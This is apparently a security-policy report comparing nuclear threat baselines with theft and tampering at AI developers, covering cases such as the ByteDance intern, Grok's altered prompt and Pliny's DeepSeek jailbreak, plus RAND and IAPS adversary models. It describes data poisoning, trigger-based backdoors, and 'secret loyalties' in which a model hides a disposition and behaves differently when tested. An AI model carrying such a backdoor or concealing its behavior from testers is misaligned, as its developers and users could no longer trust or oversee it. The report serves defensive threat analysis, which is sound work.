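Reactor design can reduce the danger of sabotage without making theft any harder. In *Domestic Safeguards & Security Challenges for HALEU*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory project, Gemmill, Cheng and colleagues pointed out that developers of new reactors hope to spend much less on security because their designs are safer. But a reactor's ability to cool itself doesn't protect the fresh HALEU stored nearby from theft.

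A two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with sensitive equipment or material, helps protect against both theft and sabotage because a malicious employee must find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Background checks and locked doors also help against both, so separate plans for theft and sabotage would still share many controls.

| Control | Use against theft | Use against sabotage |
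|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Can reveal missing material, sometimes months later | Almost none |
| Exit searches and radiation detectors | Can stop material leaving | Almost none |
| Pursuit and recovery | Can undo the theft before harm follows | None once a release has begun |
| Protected vital areas | Little, unless the material is inside | Keep attackers from completing a damaging combination |
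| Redundant safety systems | None | Prevent a release after partial damage |
| Two-person work | Makes it harder to take material alone | Makes it harder to damage equipment alone |

### Luch, 1992

Between May and September 1992, a chemical engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. He took roughly 50 to 70 grams at a time, some two dozen times, and kept it at home. He hoped to sell it for enough to buy things like a refrigerator. He later described the thefts in an interview for *Loose Nukes* (1996), a documentary by the American television program Frontline.

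Luch did not notice because its accounts allowed for about 3% of the uranium to be lost irretrievably in processing. The engineer wasted less than that and kept the difference. If his real losses were 1%, for example, he could hide 1.5 kilograms by processing 75 kilograms, and the books would still balance.

The police caught him by luck. In October he set out for Moscow to look for a buyer, and at the Podolsk railway station he met acquaintances who had stolen batteries from their workplace. Police arrested the group over the batteries and found the uranium.

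A larger guard force would have made little difference, because the engineer was supposed to be there and no single trip looked like an attack. A radiation detector at the exit was the control most likely to catch him, although shielding can defeat one. It would also have helped if Luch had measured its actual waste instead of accepting a standard allowance. The IAEA's sample threat description lets states include this kind of "protracted" theft, which a baseline covering only armed raids would have missed.

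An AI developer cannot rely on this kind of accounting, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The developer can measure how much data leaves its network, but a thief who sends the weights out in small pieces over many weeks poses the same difficulty as the theft of 60 grams of uranium.

### Doel 4, 2014

On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 liters of lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The valve was meant to let staff empty the oil quickly into an underground tank during a fire, but there was no fire. The turbine ran dry and overheated. The reactor shut down automatically, and no radiation escaped.

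The damage kept the reactor out of service until December. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard put the cost at $100 million to $200 million. Investigators concluded the act was deliberate and suspected someone with authorized access, but after years of inquiry they had not identified the culprit.

Staff discovered the sabotage when the turbine malfunctioned. The saboteur had finished by then, so guards had nobody to interrupt. Exit searches would have found nothing, because the saboteur had nothing to carry out. Requiring staff to work in pairs near the valve might have prevented the sabotage, and a camera might at least have identified the culprit. An alarm on the valve could also have given operators a chance to close it before the turbine lost all its oil. Electrabel, the plant's operator, afterwards installed more cameras and required staff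 to work in pairs in some areas.

The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The defense succeeded by the standard of radiological sabotage, since the safety systems worked and the public was never in danger, but it failed badly by the owner's standard. Whoever writes a baseline has to specify which standard applies. An AI developer would face the same choice over tampering that ruins a training run but never reaches a user. Such tampering may cost the company a lot of money without causing the kind of harm a public rule exists to prevent.

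### Two agencies, similar material

American agencies have set different requirements even for the same crime and the same kind of material. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared two agencies in *DOE and NRC Have Different Security Requirements for Protecting Weapons-Grade Material from Terrorist Attacks* (2007). Both oversaw sites with Category I material, DOE at its own facilities and the NRC at privately owned fuel plants. GAO found that DOE made its sites prepare for a stronger attacking force than the NRC did. It recommended that the two agencies develop a common design basis threat, since terrorists could do the same harm with material from either kind of site.

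The agencies also sort material differently, which complicates any claim that one is simply stricter. The NRC goes mainly by the amount and enrichment of the uranium. DOE also asks how much work a thief would have to do to turn the material into a weapon. The categories in Horowitz's study and in DOE's 2026 order give these results for 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb:

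| Form of the material | NRC category | DOE category |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched metal | I | I |
| Highly enriched oxide | I | II |
| Uranium enriched to 15% | II | IV |

A Category II label does not mean the same guards and fences at both agencies, so readers cannot tell from the table which site is safer. DOE's approach fits the thief's problem better, because turning oxide into metal takes time and skill. DOE's approach also depends on roll-up, which means adding together material that a thief could collect from separate places. Two stores that each hold 10 kilograms of highly enriched oxide are both Category II, but a thief who could empty both would have 20 kilograms, which is Category I. The 2026 order requires sites to consider roll-up wherever the assumed thieves could bring the material together.

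DOE's threat policy has changed several times since GAO reported. In 2008 the department issued a Graded Security Protection Policy, which DOE's 2016 order, *Protection Program Operations*, still used as the basis for protecting its sites. Under that order, inspectors tested sites with mock attacks at the baseline strength and could also run stronger ones to look for weaknesses in case the threat grew. By 2021 DOE was using a design basis threat again, and it rewrote its physical protection order to match that baseline's levels of protection (Hojnacke, *Security Policy Updates*, 2023).

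More recently, the department has moved toward local decisions. An August 2025 order from DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy replaced the department-wide threat order at that office's facilities. Under the August 2026 order, only the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, still has to start from the design basis threat. Every other part of the department now defines its own adversary for each site, including numbers, equipment and tactics, and decides how much risk to accept. DOE says uniform rules wasted money and got in the way of its work.

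DOE and the NRC have agreed more easily on what security should achieve. PHMSA compared their rules for shipments of used fuel and similar material, and judged DOE's equivalent to the NRC's in combined effect, though worded differently. Both sets of rules are meant to minimize theft and sabotage and to make recovery easier. The August 2026 order replaced two of the four DOE documents in that comparison, but the old requirements stay in force in existing contracts until DOE formally changes them.

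The new freedom to set each site's adversary locally makes more sense for sabotage than for theft. The harm from sabotage depends on the facility's design, its contents and who lives nearby, so a remote laboratory can reasonably plan for a weaker attack than one beside a city. Stolen weapons material is equally dangerous wherever it came from, and thieves can choose the site with the weakest guards. GAO made this argument for a common baseline, and it still holds for theft. The 2026 order does not distinguish between sabotage and theft, and outside the nuclear weapons agency it allows local decisions for both.

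## Known thefts and tampering at AI companies

AI developers have far fewer past attacks to learn from than nuclear regulators do. The best-documented theft did not involve model weights, and most of the known tampering was crude enough for users or colleagues to notice.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer on the team that develops its supercomputing data centers. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He downloaded the pages in December 2023, two weeks before he quit. Prosecutors said the thefts began while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*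 (2026).

Ding took secrets about the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models, including designs for chips meant to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia. The documents could help someone build infrastructure for training models, but they did not include model weights.

The Ding case would therefore count as a success under a baseline that aims only to keep a full copy of the weights from leaving the network. The baseline's controls could also miss such a theft, because a cap on outgoing data that stops a model could still let the documents through. Even at a megabyte per page, 2,000 pages take up 2 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes.

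According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. When Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, Ding told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work. That month the company also learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a startup. Google searched its logs of his network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first one.

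A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He let the theft counts stand, though he thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

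On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in the legal news service MLex, or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

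After the August ruling, this case is not good evidence of state-backed theft. Prosecutors proved only that the adversary was an employee who wanted to get ahead in business. He may have had help or encouragement that they couldn't prove, but a developer that plans for foreign intelligence services needs grounds other than this case.

### Leaked weights

Weights have leaked as well, though in the two best-known cases the developer had already given them to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public site. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and described it as a compressed version of an old model.

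Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Both companies also found out quickly, because the leakers posted the files publicly. A thief who kept the weights for private use would not have alerted the companies this way.

### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for disrupting model training. He had worked there since 2021, partly on image generation. Tian admits to interfering with a colleague's experiments, but says he did much less than the company and several former colleagues allege. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, compared the three accounts after Tian gave a podcast interview in October 2026.

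| | Tian | ByteDance | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five times in some 10 days | June and July 2024 | March to late July 2024 |
| Target | One other intern's programs | A research project | An image project, then a larger video project |
| Method | Stopped or stalled programs | Wrote and altered code to disrupt training | Altered shared training software, stopped jobs and corrupted a borrowed model's weights |
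| Motive | To punish an intern who shut down other people's work | Anger at how the team shared out resources | Competition for computing power |

The colleagues' version is the most detailed and the most serious. They say training on the video project at first broke down every day or two, and later could barely run for two or three hours. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Tian sat in on the meetings about the faults, and the colleagues allege that he changed his code based on what they planned to check next. No court has ruled on these allegations. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the news site ifeng, found that two of three signatories it checked from the colleagues' statement were joint first authors on the video project.

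According to the colleagues, the discovery was partly luck. On July 30, someone investigating another fault noticed altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it, and Tian said he had been studying the code. The next day, a colleague found suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder.

According to the same account, the lead researcher on the image project fixed a persistent fault in March by downloading a fresh copy of a public model the project relied on, but nobody established what had been wrong with the old copy. If Tian had corrupted it, as the colleagues allege, comparing its hash with that of the published file would have revealed the change and given them an earlier chance to catch him.

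ByteDance did not comment publicly on the incident until October 2024, after a report circulated on the messaging service WeChat. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training, but said that no commercial project was harmed and that rumors of 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. The following month it sued the intern, Tian, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

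The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that he also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian calls the award fair. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October 2026. By then Tian had raised nearly $30 million for an AI startup.

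In all three accounts, Tian stole nothing and left no backdoor in a released model. The damage was lost computing time and work. Like the ruined turbine at Doel 4, it cost the owner money but did not endanger the public.

### Grok's altered instructions

In the early hours of May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

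Users noticed almost immediately, and the chatbot seemed normal again the next day. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that whoever made it had got around its code review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt and began publishing Grok's system prompts so outsiders could review them.

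The repair was simple because the weights had not changed and xAI only had to restore some text. Publishing the prompts should make a repeat easier to spot, though it wouldn't reveal a change made during training.

xAI did not identify the person who made the change or explain how it got through, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the employee went rogue or followed a manager's wishes that the company later disowned. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, xAI left a known gap open for three months.

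### Pliny the Liberator and DeepSeek

Banerjee and Aarne credit a researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator with poisoning DeepSeek R1. Pliny publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Many of them are in public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The account comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's program that pays people for finding flaws in AI models. 0DIN's *Poison in the Pipeline* describes earlier conversations about planting material in public datasets, in which participants expected any effect to take around six months to appear. It then reports that a prompt from Pliny's repositories got past R1's safeguards without a live internet connection, and concludes that the prompt worked only because DeepSeek had trained the model on that material.

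R1 was running offline, so it could not have looked the text up while answering. This doesn't establish that training was responsible, because a well-written jailbreak can work on a model that has never encountered it. A stronger test would be to try the same prompt on a version of R1 trained without the repositories. DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can run R1 offline but cannot make that comparison.

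At around the same time, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, with an 11-word prompt, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. The prompt made the model's search tool fetch text that Pliny had put online months before. The mechanism matters because Alibaba could have stopped this attack by blocking the page or switching off the search tool, whereas anything R1 learned in training would remain in every copy of its weights.

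Even if 0DIN is right about R1, the case is not the kind of secret backdoor that worries Banerjee and Aarne, because Pliny had published the text publicly and was eager for people to know that it worked. The case is better evidence that outsiders can try to influence training at almost no cost than that they can secretly control the result.

### One package, both crimes

Attackers can also reach AI developers through software that many of them use. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software and gave it the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive the fake component, which collected files and login keys from their machines and sent them out. PyTorch's maintainers warned users and replaced the component.

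The attacker altered code to steal, so the incident counts as both tampering and theft. A similar package could have interfered with training instead. Checking where each component came from would help against both theft and tampering.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Apparent motive | Access | Time to discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Business gain | Ordinary employee account | About 19 months | Lost trade secrets |
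| LLaMA leak | Unknown | Copy shared with researchers | About a week after release | Lost control over who used the model |
| Tian | Disputed | Intern's account on shared machines | 10 days to over 4 months, depending on the account | Lost computing and staff time |
| Grok | Unknown, with a political message | Employee who bypassed review | Hours | False claims shown to users |
| Pliny and DeepSeek | To demonstrate a weakness | None | Public once it worked | Answers the developer had tried to block |

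Ding and Tian would fit the same adversary description, an employee or intern acting alone with ordinary access and some skill at covering his tracks. Logs helped expose both of them, but Google needed to notice files going to a private account, while ByteDance needed to notice unapproved edits to code. Ding also had to use the stolen files elsewhere, which gave him away, whereas Tian had no reason to take anything out of the company.

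Pliny, who needed no access to the developer's systems, is the one adversary here without a counterpart among the thieves.

### Why the record is biased

Each of these cases became public in a way that a more competent attack would not. Ding advertised his startup, the leakers posted the weights, Grok's users could read its answers, and Pliny wanted an audience. An agent who quietly copied weights for a government would leave no such public evidence, and neither would a successful backdoor.

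Companies also keep some incidents secret. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details about the design of the company's technology. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. Cade Metz first reported the theft in the New York Times in July 2024. Some laws now require developers to report serious safety incidents, but a theft of research secrets may not qualify.

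A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the public record. Suppose there are 10 crude and 10 covert acts of tampering, developers discover nine of the crude ones and one of the covert ones, and half of all discoveries become public. On average, the record would contain 4.5 crude cases and 0.5 covert ones. Readers would conclude that 90% of tampering is crude, when the true figure is 50%.

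Reports can also overstate incidents. The first rumors about ByteDance may have inflated the damage, and a company embarrassed by its own decision has a motive to call it unauthorized. The known cases are therefore better evidence of what employees and outsiders have managed to do than of how often they try, and they don't set an upper limit on what a developer should prepare for.

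## Two published adversary models: RAND on weight theft, IAPS on tampering

A developer who writes a threat baseline has to rely on expert judgment as well as past incidents. Two American research institutes have published such judgments. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described the attackers who might steal a model, and Banerjee and Aarne of IAPS later described those who might tamper with one. The two lists of attackers overlap a good deal. RAND estimated what attackers with a given staff and budget could do, but did not rank them by how likely they were to try. Banerjee and Aarne ranked attackers by likelihood but gave no budgets or staff numbers.

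### Five tiers of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help it sorted attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", or OC. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reprinted the definitions, which come to this:

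| Tier | Staff | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, existing access |
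| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists in several fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

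Attackers in each tier can do everything that those in lower tiers can. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

OC3 groups two very different attackers, crime syndicates and insiders. An insider has much less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND put the two together because a solid defense against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. Linwei Ding at Google and the ByteDance intern would both belong in this tier.

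RAND then listed 38 ways to get at the weights, called attack vectors, in nine groups. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. Most have already worked against real targets, though not necessarily AI companies. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. Eight vectors scored 1 for all three lower tiers and above 1 for at least one of the top two.

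The scores help define five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching tier of attacker. As a rule, a defense belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack vector that the defense blocks. For example, if the experts gave one kind of wiretap a 1 for the first three tiers and a 3 for OC4, defenses against it would first appear at SL4.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, mainly by cutting the number of people with access and making them use the weights through software that restricts copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. In 2024, RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5.

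RAND's framework has all three parts of a threat baseline: an adversary (one of the tiers), an outcome to prevent (theft of the weights), and a required level of confidence, which is lower for the higher tiers. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. The experts also disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower tiers are therefore a firmer basis for planning.

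The feasibility scores also describe a single operation. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 40%. A developer that expects repeated attempts would have to state its confidence over a period, such as a year, rather than for one attack.

### What RAND left out

RAND limited its study to "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. It acknowledged that a model's integrity matters but excluded it from the study, and it left data poisoning off its list of attack vectors because poisoning is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. It considered manipulation of a model only as a step toward theft. For example, a thief might manipulate a model that a company uses to spot malicious traffic on its network, so that the theft goes unnoticed.

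RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than training data. Developers collect much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they do not have exclusive control of it and cannot easily keep it secret. This is a sensible way to choose what to protect from theft, but it gives the wrong priority for tampering, because outsiders who can supply training data can also poison it.

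In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They too focused on confidentiality and considered integrity only where it affects secrecy. Drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, they listed 44 vectors. Most come from the 2024 list, but six are specific to insights, including former employees who talk about their work and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. Workshop participants pointed out that a major idea could leak through an overheard phone call, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent.

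The 2026 study has a separate set of five security levels for insights. A developer could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought adversaries were more interested in the weights. The five tiers of attacker stayed the same, so RAND now has one scale of adversaries with two sets of controls, and someone could add a third set for tampering in the same way. The precedent is imperfect because copying a file and learning an idea are both theft, so RAND did not have to ask in either study whether people who want to change a model are different from people who want to steal it.

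The 2026 study also shows how theft and tampering can each make the other easier. It counts new methods of cleaning training data as insights, so the filter designs that the fictional Chinese officers studied in the 2028 scenario could qualify. Better protection of those designs would make poisoning harder. In one of the six new vectors, an adversary instead tampers in order to steal, poisoning training data so that the finished model reveals the developer's insights when someone uses a trigger.

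### Degrading a model and turning it

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into two kinds by the attacker's goal. In "model sabotage", the attacker makes the model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run. This is a narrower idea than sabotage at a nuclear site. In "model subversion", the attacker makes the model work for the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is fairly easy to detect because developers constantly measure performance. A subverted model can perform as well on ordinary tests as one that hasn't been tampered with.

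Their three forms of subversion differ mainly in how hard they are to find:

- **Political bias** affects answers on many subjects, so testers can find it by asking a lot of political questions.
- **A backdoor** stays hidden until its trigger appears, so testers may never see it.
- **A secret loyalty** is a trained disposition to advance one party's interests without disclosing it. The model needs no trigger and adapts its behavior to the situation, including to being tested.

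Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat. They thought the models of the time were not capable enough to scheme for anyone, but expected this to change soon. In a blog post, Banerjee adds that the threat depends on an attacker being able to train a chosen disposition into a model reliably, and on other people finding it hard to prove that the disposition is there. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain. If training were too imprecise to give a model dependable values, a conspirator would also struggle to give it a dependable loyalty.

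The attacker can use either kind of tampering before or after pre-training, or replace the finished model. Later training may remove poison added before pre-training, while poison added afterward goes through less training that could remove it. Replacing the model avoids the developer's data checks entirely, but users will notice if the replacement doesn't perform like the original. The easiest way to make one that does is to start from a stolen copy, so a successful swap may require stealing the weights first.

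Banerjee and Aarne leave out attacks on the training infrastructure, such as bugs that slow a developer down, though they consider them quite plausible. This excludes most of what the ByteDance intern is said to have done in one of the best-documented cases of tampering at an AI company. RAND's study does not cover his actions either, because he stole nothing.

### Who is likely to tamper

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely human tamperers. States have strategic motives, large budgets and a record of similar attacks, such as the Triton malware used against industrial control systems. But a state that gets caught risks retaliation, and it may not want to use up a zero-day (a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about) on a target of moderate importance. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne concede that states were unlikely to degrade a rival's models given AI's capabilities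 at the time. They expect the motive to grow as AI becomes central to weapons.

Insiders come next, rated moderately likely. They may be working for a foreign intelligence service or acting out of ideology or a grievance. They know the systems and where the monitoring is weak, but they risk prison. That risk varies by case. American espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether the main computer crime law covers an employee who subverts a model using authorized access.

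Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among the insiders. A chief executive could have engineers train a model to favor his interests and then use it to influence policy or public debate. Ordinary controls work poorly against him because he can overrule the security staff, give a business reason for unusual access and influence any internal review. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence of what powerful executives do when nobody holds them to account. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, since its diesel cars ran software that cut emissions properly only when it detected a test. Although these companies deceived regulators and customers for years, their cases don't show that anyone can build a dependable secret loyalty in a model.

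An executive would probably also need help. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the data and weights and attract less attention than their bosses. Requiring two people to approve every training change would not stop an executive who can appoint both, but more people would be able to report the executive.

RAND also mentions executives in its last vector, "organizationally approved access", in which a company's leaders knowingly let an outsider in, perhaps for money. An executive acting for himself does not fit a model of weight theft because he already controls the weights. The tiers do not describe him well either, because they measure staff, money, skill and access, and his main advantage is his authority over the defenders.

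Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorist groups as moderately likely to try tampering but less likely than states to succeed. They expect crude methods, such as poisoning public data, from groups with small budgets and modest skills. RAND, by contrast, puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, with up to $1 million and ten professionals. Both descriptions probably fit some groups, so a baseline has to state an adversary's capabilities as well as its type.

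Banerjee and Aarne's list also includes misaligned AI systems. It leaves out criminal gangs, which they think can make more money in easier ways.

### Why a state might want a rival's model to fail

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a more specific reason for a state to tamper. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is now head of AI at Meta.) Suppose one country is close to building AI that far exceeds human abilities. Losing control of the AI would endanger every country, while keeping control might give the builder weapons that its rivals cannot counter. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fear of such attacks to restrain countries, much as the fear of nuclear retaliation did, and call this "Mutual Assured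 AI Malfunction".

The attacks they describe escalate from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. In covert sabotage, recruited or blackmailed insiders alter the weights or training data, or hackers quietly spoil the training so that the finished model disappoints. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so this sabotage is easy to mistake for bad luck. Their example escalation ladder puts stolen weights on the same rung as covertly degraded training. The two may be about equally provocative between governments, even though they harm the victim in different ways.

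This is an argument about incentives, and partly a recommendation, since Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects. It does not show that anyone has tried. Banerjee cites two precedents. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon. Banerjee knows of no other successful cases, though he points out that the best operations would stay secret. Both precedents involved a nuclear program, so they are weak evidence that a state would attack a company selling chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and leave the ordinary services alone.

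Their argument also explains why a state would degrade a rival's model better than why it would give the model a hidden loyalty. A government that only wants a rival's project to fail can achieve that by making the model perform poorly. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about hidden loyalties, which they call subversion. The motive for subversion is closer to ordinary spying, because the attacker wants the rival to finish the model and rely on it. A baseline for tampering by states should therefore specify which of the two outcomes it covers.

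### Who wants the weights and who wants to change them

Comparing the two models gives a rough picture of each adversary's interests. Some entries are inferences from the adversary's situation, since neither institute compared theft and tampering this way.

| Adversary | Reason to steal weights | Reason to tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Sale, extortion or unrestricted use | Little, since simpler crimes pay better |
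| State behind in AI | To catch up | To slow the leader, or to spy and do damage through its models |
| State ahead in AI | Little, beyond learning what the rival can do | To keep the rival behind |
| Terrorist group | Help with weapons or hacking | Propaganda, or failures in military systems |
| Executive | None | A model loyal to him |
| Employee with a grievance | Money or revenge | Revenge |
| Outsider showing off | Fame, but the theft is difficult | Fame, with no break-in needed |

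Criminals are the clearest example of adversaries who want to steal weights but not tamper with models, while executives want the opposite. Most other adversaries could want either, and a state's preference may change with its position in the AI race. A country that is a year behind gains a great deal from a stolen model. One that is a year ahead gains almost nothing from theft but may still want to hold its rival back through tampering.

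The most capable thieves are also the most likely to have a motive to tamper. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND study, said a national crash program to build AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government in that position to sabotage its competitors. A developer that already plans for OC5 theft can use the same foreign spy service in its tampering baseline.

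Theft and tampering may differ more in which employees are recruited than in who recruits them. RAND explains that a spy can hide who he works for and tell each employee a story that suits the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive might agree to leak a model. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might refuse, since leaking it would help another developer, but agree to spoil a training run. Staff screening that looks only for people who might leak secrets could miss the second employee.

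Tampering can also give an attacker some of the benefits of theft. Banerjee describes a backdoor that works as a password. The model refuses dangerous requests from everyone except the person who knows the phrase. That person can misuse the model as an ordinary customer, without stealing the weights or paying for computers to run them. Unlike a thief who has the weights, however, that person still depends on the developer, who might notice the misuse and close the account.

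### Which ways in work for both

RAND did not sort its 38 vectors by whether they let an attacker change anything, but its descriptions make a rough sorting possible. Five of them mainly allow copying or listening:

- Extraction, which means working out weights from a large number of the model's answers.
- Distillation, which means training an imitation on those answers.
- Side channels, which are signals such as sound or power use that leak from equipment.
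- Wiretaps and other eavesdropping.
- Forgotten or poorly guarded copies of the weights.

A backup on an old server shows the difference most clearly. It is as valuable to a thief as the original, but a tamperer achieves nothing by altering it unless the developer later restores it. The difference is less clear for side channels and wiretaps, because an attacker who picks up a password that way can log in and make changes.

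The other 33 could all let an attacker alter a model, its data or its code, at least in some circumstances. An attacker who runs his own code on a training server, bribes the right engineer or takes over an administrator's account can usually write data as well as read it. RAND's evidence that these vectors work includes attacks meant to destroy things, such as Stuxnet, the NotPetya malware that wiped computers around the world, and the 2015 break-in at a Ukrainian power company. RAND also cites the hacking campaign that Google made public in January 2010. The hackers stole trade secrets from Google, and a Wired headline that year reported that they could have altered source code too.

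Whether a break-in allows tampering depends on the compromised account's permissions. A researcher's account may be able to run a model but not overwrite it, and a data contractor's account may be able to add training examples but not access the weights. A developer can separate the two risks by letting only a few people copy weights and a different few change data or code. An attacker would then have to compromise different accounts to steal the model and to tamper with it. This separation is harder to maintain during training, when the software has to read and rewrite the weights constantly.

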